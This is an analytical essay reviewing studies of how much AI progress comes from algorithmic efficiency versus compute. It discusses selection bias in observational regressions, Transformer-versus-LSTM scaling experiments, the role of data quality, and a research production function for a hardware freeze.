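Whitfill's main evidence that the bias might be large in practice is a discrepancy between estimates of β. DeepMind's scaling experiments and a later reanalysis gave about 0.37. Those experiments kept the algorithms fixed, so hidden quality could not vary with scale. Ho and colleagues' observational fit gives 0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.062). Measured progress is the coefficient on the date divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Dividing Ho and colleagues' 0.99 log units a year by nine gives 0.11, which would mean an efficiency gain of 12 per cent a year instead of 170 per cent. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

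Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two studies could differ for many reasons besides selection. His formula gives another reason to doubt it. Selection distorts both the slope and the coefficient on the date, but the factor of nine corrects only the slope. For selection to shrink the slope from 0.37 to 0.04, s/v would have to be −0.89. Ho and colleagues' coefficients imply that better methods made data more effective by about 0.9 log units a year. With these numbers, the formula gives a true rate of progress below zero unless datasets grew by less than about 12 per cent a year, and they grew much faster. If Whitfill's simplified equation is a fair guide, selection alone would explain the gap only if methods had been getting worse throughout the period, so some of the gap must have another cause.

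Ho and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the range of their data. In their fit, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, which is close to the −0.048 that OpenAI researchers found in 2020 but far from DeepMind's exponent. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The OpenAI and DeepMind curves have similar slopes over most of that range, so it is hard to tell them apart with these data. Since the OpenAI figure also came from experiments, a small exponent is not by itself a sign of selection.

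Ho and colleagues also considered whether leaving out the irreducible loss had lowered their exponents. The effect can be large. If only a fifth of the loss is due to limited data, an exponent of 0.37 in that fifth looks like 0.07 in the total loss. They gave this explanation little weight because their exponents barely changed when they added a term for irreducible loss. But the fitted value of that term was approximately zero, so this check cannot show that irreducible loss doesn't matter.

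Ho concedes the criticism but still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year. One of his reasons is a comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They used about the same training compute, but the later one does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He estimates from this that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Holding the developer and the compute fixed removes much of the selection problem, but a recent small model may still have had help from larger ones.

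### Which way the bias runs

Whitfill argues that s could be positive or negative. The firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because good data engineering and good research tend to go together. That would make s positive, and the published rates of algorithmic progress would be too low. But good algorithms also reduce the need for scale. Suppose Anthropic and xAI are competing to release the best model, and Anthropic's algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset. If Anthropic cares only about being ahead, it has no reason to use more data. Better algorithms would then go with smaller scale, so s would be negative and the published rates would be too high.

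The sign of s may well depend on which developers are in the sample. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, every major developer gets more out of its compute than the small developers do, so s is likely to be positive in a sample that mixes leading laboratories with hobbyists. Among the major developers, s may be negative, because specialists in small models show a weak tendency to be more efficient.

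How researchers select models can create a negative correlation between compute and research quality where none existed. When a paper reported ten or more models, Ho and colleagues prioritized those with the best results. A small model usually needs good methods to be included under such a rule, while a large one can be included with ordinary methods. Studies of the frontier select even more strongly, because a model can reach it through either compute or ingenuity.

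Comparing two estimates weakly suggests that s/v is negative. In 2025, Ho and colleagues obtained a 6-fold rate from model families, compared with a 20-fold rate from their regression with release dates. If the 6-fold rate is correct and compute grew fourfold a year, s/v must be about −0.27 for the formula to produce the 20-fold rate. But the ranges around the two estimates overlap almost completely, and errors in the compute figures would produce the same pattern.

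### Inputs that grew together

Whitfill assumes that hidden quality has no trend, because he counts any trend as algorithmic progress. This is harmless when describing how fast compute requirements fell, but it matters a great deal for a causal interpretation, because h then includes the effect of everything that rose steadily over the period. As laboratories built larger models, they also hired researchers, raised money, ran more experiments and bought better data. The Epoch AI essay mentions that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data.

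If an analyst leaves the release date out of the regression, it attributes all of this to compute. In the extreme case where every model lies exactly on the trend, the estimated slope is too steep by a factor of 1 + h/m, which is 1.7 in the worked example. If the analyst includes the date, the regression attributes the effect to "algorithmic progress" instead, but doesn't show whether that progress came from people, data or chips for experiments.

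These inputs did not grow perfectly smoothly either. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019. If the money behind that rise also paid for better research, the years with unusually large models also had unusually good methods. In that case s would be positive, and a regression with a smooth time trend would attribute some of the research's effect to compute.

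*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that studies have attributed the effects of compute to time. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so steadily that a trend over time is nearly the same as a trend over compute. When an innovation helps more at larger scale, a regression may therefore attribute its growing gains to time rather than compute.

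Mertens and colleagues tested whether newer methods make better use of scale by letting the slope differ between their three periods. If they do, the slope should rise. It rose from 0.64 in the earliest period to 0.80 in the latest, but this increase of 0.16 is smaller than its standard error of 0.19, so the test is inconclusive. Even a clear increase would not show where the methods came from. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of compute, researchers might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

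### What developer fixed effects remove and leave

The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' regression is a fixed effect, which absorbs anything about a company that stays the same throughout the sample, such as a lasting advantage in talent or data engineering. The regression therefore compares each major developer's larger models with its own smaller ones.

A constant for each developer doesn't account for changes within a company over time. If a developer raises a large sum midway through the sample and spends it on both chips and researchers, its constant averages its research quality before and after, so the compute slope includes part of the improvement in research. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their model-specific residuals include such changes, and they had too few observations to estimate developer effects that vary over time.

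A developer fixed effect also doesn't account for decisions a company makes separately for each model. The 41-fold gap in efficiency remains even with this control, and the gap is 186-fold on a separate mathematics test. The estimated slope is too steep if companies save their best training methods for their largest runs, and too shallow if they focus on improving small models that are cheap to serve.

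Timing within a period is a further problem, because each period lasts nine months to a year, and both compute and methods can improve in that time. The researchers tried quarterly constants and smooth time trends instead, and their estimates of company advantages and of how much each factor explains hardly changed. The choice of periods therefore seems to matter little, but all these versions assume that time affects every developer alike.

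Controlling for a real confounder can also increase the bias. The bias depends on s/v, and a fixed effect removes variation in compute along with variation in quality. Suppose s is 0.25 and v is 1, and adding developer effects halves s but cuts v to a quarter. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which moves the estimate further from the truth.

Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median of compute and, using fixed effects in both halves, found a slope of 1.10 among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones. By the usual conversion, shared progress over the sample was equivalent to about 1.7 times more compute for the smaller models and about 51 times more for the larger ones. A negative s would produce a low slope together with fast algorithmic progress, but so would methods that really had improved most at large scale. The return to compute may also differ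 across the benchmark's range. Each half has only 61 models, and the estimate for the smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

### Errors in the compute figures

All of this assumes that analysts know how much compute each model used, but they don't know this for many proprietary models. Mertens and colleagues took the sizes of 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes outside estimates, and describe these figures as highly uncertain.

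Random errors do not cancel out in a regression on compute. If recorded log compute equals true log compute plus an unrelated error with variance w, the estimated slope shrinks by a factor of v/(v + w). Some of the differences in recorded compute are then not real, so they have no effect on capability, and compute looks less useful than it is. The yearly trend still has to add up, so measured algorithmic progress becomes

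ĥ = (m + h)(1 + w/v) − m.

With the earlier numbers and a typical error of a factor of 1.6, w is 0.25 and measured progress is 1.6 log units a year, or 5-fold instead of 2.7-fold. If fixed effects have already cut v to 0.25, the same error raises measured progress to 30-fold a year. Purely random errors always make algorithmic progress look faster than it is.

Other mistakes can instead make the slope too steep. When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute a model used, outsiders who estimate it may be influenced by how capable the model is. They would then overestimate the compute of a model with unusually good methods. Leaving out these outside estimates avoids the problem, but it also removes most of the largest models.

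It is also unclear how to count training data. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues uses the size of the dataset, which ignores repeated passes through it. When they instead counted every token seen in training and dropped about 90 models with an unknown number of passes, the halving time fell from 8.4 to 3.5 months, equivalent to going from 2.7-fold to 11-fold progress a year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, the halving time was 9.1 months. The confidence intervals overlap, and Ho and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent, but the central estimate is evidently sensitive to how one handles missing information about training.

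If true compute grows by 1.6 log units a year but recorded compute grows by only 1.4, the missing 0.2 appears in the estimates as algorithmic progress. Post-training and synthetic data generation are the most likely sources of such a gap, because laboratories have expanded both and publish little about either.

### Distillation from larger models

Distillation involves both unmeasured research quality and uncounted compute. Studies usually leave out the teacher's compute, so the small model enters the dataset with a high ε and a low recorded scale. Every such model makes s more negative.

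A few distilled models are enough to distort the estimate. Suppose the worked example has no other source of bias, but one model in twenty is distilled, with recorded compute 30 times below the trend and the capability of a model on the trend. Then s is about −0.55 and v rises to 1.55. The regression would estimate progress at about 10-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, even though methods improved no faster.

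Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2024 study and from the main analysis of their 2025 study. Including these models in the later study lowered the estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold a year, so distillation seems to have distorted it only a little. The study's method partly limits this distortion because it takes the slope from families of models with a common recipe, so a distilled model from outside those families cannot affect the slope.

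The exclusions depend on public knowledge of how companies train their models, which is incomplete. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it was released, may have learned in part from GPT-4.5. They also expect that many recent models used synthetic data from other models, in amounts that only the companies know. Fixed effects help only if a developer relies on teacher models equally for all its models. If it distils its small models and trains its largest from scratch, the comparison within the company has the same bias as the comparison between companies.

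One way to correct the student's compute figure is to add the teacher's compute. But one teacher can train many students and may also be a product in its own right, so adding its full compute to each student's figure would count the same run several times. How much to add depends on whether the developer already has the teacher.

Whitfill proposes two ways to avoid selection bias. Researchers can run experiments where they assign compute or algorithms themselves, so that quality cannot influence scale. Failing that, they can look for an instrument, such as a natural experiment that changes compute but not the quality of algorithms. Export controls on chips are a candidate, but a laboratory short of chips may work harder on efficiency, in which case the controls would change both compute and algorithm quality.

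## What do controlled training experiments establish?

A laboratory can measure the direct effect of compute on loss for a given recipe by training several models with that recipe and changing only the amount of compute. Every run uses the same methods, which removes the selection problem that Whitfill identified. Any difference in loss beyond random variation between runs is therefore an effect of compute.

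The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, changes with the size of the model. To keep the recipe the same, experimenters therefore fix the procedure for choosing the rate, not the rate itself. The extra compute has to go into a larger model, more training tokens or both, so the measured effect includes the benefit of more data of the same kind. A laboratory that had run out of such data would gain less from extra compute.

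The experiments measure loss, but according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), pretraining loss does not always predict how well a model does on actual tasks. The experiments also usually stop before post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, hardly works below a certain scale because small models succeed too rarely, but nobody has measured how its benefit grows with compute. Because the experimenter supplies the training methods, the results can't show whether more hardware would have helped anyone discover better ones.

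### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments can also measure how much a method helps at a given scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used such experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 observational study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with ablations, which remove one component from a working system to see how much worse the system performs. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

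| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the weights | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

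These gains do not multiply. The researchers reverted four components at once to imitate an early Transformer. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but curves fitted to models of several sizes showed only a 1.33-fold loss. Including the switch from the older LSTM architecture raised the predicted gain to 21.7-fold and the measured gain to 7.9-fold. The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured, since individual training runs put the four-component figure at 2.7-fold instead of 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part performs worse in a modern system than it did among the parts it was designed for. If so, combining the published benefits of individual innovations will overstate total progress. Papers that introduce a method also tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare several.

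The team used estimates from the literature for improvements it could not test. It allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### A gap that widens with scale

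The ablations used very small models, so they would miss most of the benefit of a method that works best in large ones. To look for such methods, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters respectively. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. For each architecture they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute:

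Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the irreducible loss. Ten times more compute removes about 19 per cent of a Transformer's reducible loss but only 14 per cent of an LSTM's. The experiment measures the direct effect of compute cleanly for each architecture, but the effect differs between the two.

If the two losses are set equal, the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer rises as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain. It therefore rises as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much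 to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either architecture.

Most other innovations hardly changed the slope. The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern design's 0.093, and using AdamW instead of the simpler update rule also made little difference. The researchers therefore treat these gains as independent of scale. This approximation is reasonable within the experiments, but over seven orders of magnitude even the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would roughly double the modern design's advantage.

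They found one more scale-dependent change by calculation rather than by training models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Under that rule, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that this gave large models too little data. For the same increase in compute, its formula gives a model about 2.8 times larger and 3.5 times as much data.

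Gundlach and colleagues assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute the older rule wasted. The two rules perform almost equally well at around 10²⁰ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the 2023 frontier, the newer rule has a 3.7-fold advantage, which grows with more compute.

Extending the LSTM and Transformer curves to the same level of compute gives the following total.

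| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations treated as independent of scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the observational estimate of 22,000, but in small models the gap was a factor of 290. Efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have improved only 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold gain the paper attributes to Moore's law over a decade.

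### Why the credit has no unique division

The second section divides progress between compute and algorithmic efficiency by treating effective compute as their product. If efficiency itself rises with compute, the division depends on the architecture used for the comparison. Suppose an LSTM is trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP and a modern Transformer with 10²² FLOP. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that Transformer. Progress measured in LSTM compute is 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the actual increase in compute accounts for 5 of these, or 59 per cent. But a Transformer could have matched the original LSTM with about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Progress measured in Transformer compute is therefore 6.1 orders of magnitude, and the same increase accounts for 82 per cent.

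Both answers are correct, because the first measures the value of the new architecture at large scale and the second measures it at small scale. A Shapley decomposition would average them, but the average wouldn't predict what happens if someone removes either the compute or the architecture.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with increasing compute but keeps the same design. Its models become 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because the gap between the two architectures widens with scale. But they stay twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

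The zero result is partly assumed, because the researchers took the twofold advantage from the literature and held it constant. Forethought cites later studies that found mixture-of-experts gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one case and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in another, both growing with scale. If either is right, the imaginary laboratory would make some progress against dense Transformers. But this would strengthen the wider argument, because even more of the measured progress would then depend on larger training runs.

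Forethought also compares efficiency gains along the path that compute actually took with gains at a fixed amount of compute. Using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper, it calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 on the actual path, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

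The observational studies mostly exclude this possibility by assumption. In the capability model that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025, new methods raise the line relating capability to log compute without making it steeper. In an appendix, they consider the alternative and explain that testing it would require capability measurements at several fixed levels of compute. They had too few suitable models and left the test for later work.

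### Which advances need scale?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sort innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or do harm until models are large. Using published results, they class the Transformer as compute-dependent and put its gain in compute efficiency at 20-fold to 50-fold. For example, the base Transformer at least matched the best earlier English-to-French translation model with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

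They also place mixture-of-experts models in the second group and credit them with a gain of 7-fold to 11-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the computing time of two finished models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also differ in many other ways. The 7-fold figure deserves more weight because it comes from a comparison at equal compute.

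Sanderson's team then tested several methods on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected the advances in the first three rows of this table to be compute-independent and those in the last two to depend on compute.

| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
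| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

These results fit Sanderson and colleagues' classification only loosely, though the team reads them as confirming it. The separate gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which were supposed to be independent of scale, shrank by about a quarter when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The compute-dependent methods improved as predicted, but only from harmful to roughly neutral, so the experiment did not reach a scale at which they helped.

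Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model takes about 600,000. Some of the numbers also conflict, because the last two methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should make their gains at least 1. The table is better evidence that gains can rise or fall with scale than of how fast they change. Gundlach and colleagues provide much stronger evidence on the Transformer itself, because they tested many model sizes and fitted a curve to each architecture.

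### How far can small runs be extrapolated?

The final experiments in the Gundlach study took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The extrapolation to the 2023 frontier therefore covers about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments can't rule out a bend in either curve over that range.

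Small errors in the exponents become large errors in the total gain over that distance. The researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the observational estimate of 22,000. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second range is too wide because it includes curves that do not fit the observed losses, so the first is a fairer measure of the uncertainty. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the present figure.

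The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, which is much smaller than a 25 per cent change in the difference between the exponents. The researchers worry more about tuning. People long believed that Transformers trained badly with stochastic gradient descent, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. Researchers have studied LSTMs far less at large scale, and better settings might make their curve steeper. The experiments also used sequences of only 128 tokens, so they would miss any advantage that appears only in longer texts.

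Translation results allow a rough check of the extrapolation beyond the experimental range. Forethought reports that the curves imply a 91-fold advantage for the Transformer at the compute of the original 2017 models, while Sanderson estimates a 20-fold to 50-fold advantage for those models. The check is only rough because the tasks and rival architectures differ, but it suggests that the extrapolation may be somewhat too steep. It still supports a larger gain than the 7.9-fold measured in the smallest runs.

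The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence about how large that advantage is at the frontier. The 88 per cent figure has the same weakness as the total, although the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in the sensitivity tests.

### Better data as a rival explanation

The Gundlach team trained all its models on the same collection of web text, so the study does not test the effect of data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he allowed that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI gives a reason to take his argument seriously. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2,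 which came out almost six years earlier, but their architectures do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as increasing compute 12-fold would, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

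The experimenters chose which data to combine with which recipes, so good data could not be correlated with good recipes as it is in observational samples. But the gains from data and recipes overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is not much more than the gain from data alone. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. However, effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in units of compute, and these clearly do not.

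The results also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the web pages used in 2019, probably because the tests contain little material like The Pile's. Patel and Han expect that other kinds of data would do better on tests of programming or problem-solving. They did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and they think much of the progress of the past two years came from the latter.

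Patel and Han's result conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' result than the titles suggest. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, while the Gundlach study starts in 2012 and attributes most of its total gain to the Transformer's arrival. Both find that changes to the model recipe after the Transformer bring only modest gains in small runs. Better data could also explain the 6.5-fold gap between the 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold estimates, although the 22,000-fold estimate is for loss, not benchmark scores. The most plausible reading is that architecture mattered most over the longer period and data mattered most since 2019, at least for small-scale pretraining.

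Patel and Han doubt that compute savings capture the main value of newer recipes. Many of the changes stop training from breaking down in very large runs, or let a model fit in memory. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures almost none of these benefits. The finding that data matters more than recipes also doesn't show that compute is less important, because the experiment compares data and recipes at equal compute.

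Larger runs confirm that data matters, although they don't provide a comparable breakdown. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using about 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Average scores on ten benchmarks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset. This spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studies.

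But the benefit of better data can depend on scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports on more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Training on documents that resemble benchmark questions matched the results of training on unfiltered data with 4.7 times as much compute. The best filter became less strict as compute increased, from keeping the top 3 per cent of the data at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30 per cent at 10²³ FLOP.

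Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that filtering can even become harmful. They applied five filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered sample showed no sign of ever catching up with models of the same size trained on most of the filtered versions. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample overtook those trained on all five filtered versions after enough passes through the data. Apparently, large models could learn something useful even from poor text, and filtering had left them with too little to learn from.

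Mohri and colleagues predict that the same reversal could happen with a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at about 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than today's largest training runs use. This prediction is also extrapolated from much smaller runs, and it covers filtering, not new or synthetic data. If it holds, studies of small models will overstate how much data filtering contributes at the frontier, just as they understate the Transformer's contribution.

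## How much does algorithmic progress itself depend on hardware?

Controlled experiments can measure how much compute a known method saves. But researchers usually find new methods by running experiments, which need hardware too. If more and cheaper chips made those discoveries possible, part of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms is an indirect effect of compute.

### The objection to "time-travel" comparisons

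*Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes studies of this kind as "time-travel comparisons". Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet is one example. Someone who took the best network of 2019 back to 2012 could have matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. But nobody in 2012 could have designed that network, because researchers arrived at it through seven years of trial runs on ever better hardware. The 44-fold figure includes the compute needed to train the finished network but not the compute used to find it.

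If the objection is right, compute's share of past progress is a lower bound on its causal role. Anyone who treats 56 per cent as compute's whole contribution assumes that the other 44 per cent would have happened on the old hardware.

The objection can hold even if good ideas are plentiful, because researchers may need hardware to find out which ideas are good. The participant's example is the shortcut connection, which lets signals skip some of a network's layers. By this account, researchers had the idea in 1989 but could not use it until they had enough compute to show that it worked.

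A more recent case is DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons the correction took two years: the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and exposing it took an expensive series of large runs. Either reason would make the discovery dependent on hardware. However, a participant in the discussion *revisiting algorithmic progress* cites the same discovery as typical of research that needs only small experiments, whose results people then extrapolate. The two accounts can be reconciled because "small" is relative to the frontier. Another reply in that discussion points out that an experiment can be small compared with the largest runs and still use a tremendous amount of compute.

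Compute may also help discovery by making good methods easier to recognise. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would be perhaps 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and nobody could miss that advantage. In a small run, a badly built Transformer might lose to a well-tuned rival. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, counters that if a method's benefit changes predictably with scale, careful researchers could in principle forecast a large gain from small runs, even if the method does nothing or some harm in those runs. Outsiders can't tell how many of the methods labs now keep secret are that predictable.

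### Chips frozen in 2011

Supporters of the objection imagine that chips stopped improving in 2011, when a new high-end graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. If compute accounts for half of progress, and losing its growth only halves the speed, then the twelve years to 2023 would have taken the field to where it actually stood in 2017, when a program could beat every human professional at Go. Around 2035, someone would train GPT-4 on chips from 2011. This is hard to believe, so a 50 per cent share cannot mean that progress would run at half speed without better chips.

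That is a good argument against turning a share into a forecast, but it is weaker evidence about where algorithms come from. GPT-4 on 2011 chips is implausible mainly because the final training run would need far too many of them, even for someone who already had the complete recipe. Compute's share already includes this direct effect. The objection is about what researchers with 2011 chips would have discovered, and intuition is less helpful there. By Forethought's account of the controlled experiments, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute even at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a modest budget might have been enough to notice the advantage.

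The thought experiment also holds the quality of chips fixed, but not their number. Laboratories could have bought more of the old chips as investment grew, though each operation would have cost more than it actually did.

Conversely, if researchers in 2008 had been given today's data centres, they would probably not have produced GPT-3 the next year. They would still have had to decide which experiments to run, write the code and interpret the results, which may take longer than waiting for the runs to finish. Hardware seems necessary but not sufficient, though this doesn't settle how much a moderate change in hardware would matter.

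Researchers short of compute might also turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Without large runs, nobody could validate a method that helps only at large scale. Those who see compute as the main driver of AI progress reply that shortages mostly lead researchers to hand-designed tweaks of no lasting value.

This disagreement matters for the claim about a lower bound. If redirected research were productive enough, the new algorithms would make up for some of the lost training compute, and the total effect of hardware could be smaller than its direct effect. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, in which capability equals

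min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If T stops growing, capability can never exceed T², however good the research.

### A production function for research

The equation for algorithmic progress in the first section had research compute as its only input. To include people, let R stand for research effort, which laboratories produce from research compute E and staff L:

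R = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Economists call this a production function. The weight γ sets the importance of compute relative to staff. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per employee by σ per cent.

When σ is above 1, compute and staff are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a larger team might design its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a fixed amount of compute caps research effort no matter how many people the laboratory hires. This would happen if every idea eventually had to be tested with a lot of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas function, R = E^γ × L^(1−γ), and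 doubling compute always multiplies research effort by 2^γ.

Cunningham and colleagues can do much of their analysis without knowing σ. They measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. To see why spending shares are the right weights, consider a laboratory that spends $2 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff. One per cent more compute costs $20 million, while one per cent more staff costs $10 million. If the laboratory spends its money well, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research, so the extra compute adds twice as much research as the extra staff and should have twice the weight. If the laboratory misjudges how much each input adds, its spending shares still reflect what it believes they add.

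They then define the return to research as

growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort.

When growth is steady, this ratio equals λ/φ in the earlier equation, where λ determines how strongly research effort speeds up discovery, and φ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. In their rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency, staff and research compute all triple each year, which gives a return of 1.

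### What a freeze would leave

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in the simple accounting. Suppose also that research compute grows fourfold a year, that staff doubles, and that the two have equal weight. In logarithms, research effort grows by

½ ln 4 + ½ ln 2 = 1.04 a year,

and the return to research is ln 3 / 1.04, or about 1.06.

If laboratories keep their present chips but never get more, only their staff still grows, and research effort grows by ½ ln 2, or 0.35, a year. Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows by 1.06 × 0.35 = 0.37 a year, which is a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. With growing compute, effective compute grew by ln 12, or 2.48, a year, so progress continues at about 15 per cent of its earlier rate.

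The simple accounting predicts 44 per cent, because it holds training compute constant while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. In this example, hardware growth is responsible for 85 per cent of progress. Of those 85 percentage points, 56 come from larger training runs and 29 from the research that additional hardware makes possible.

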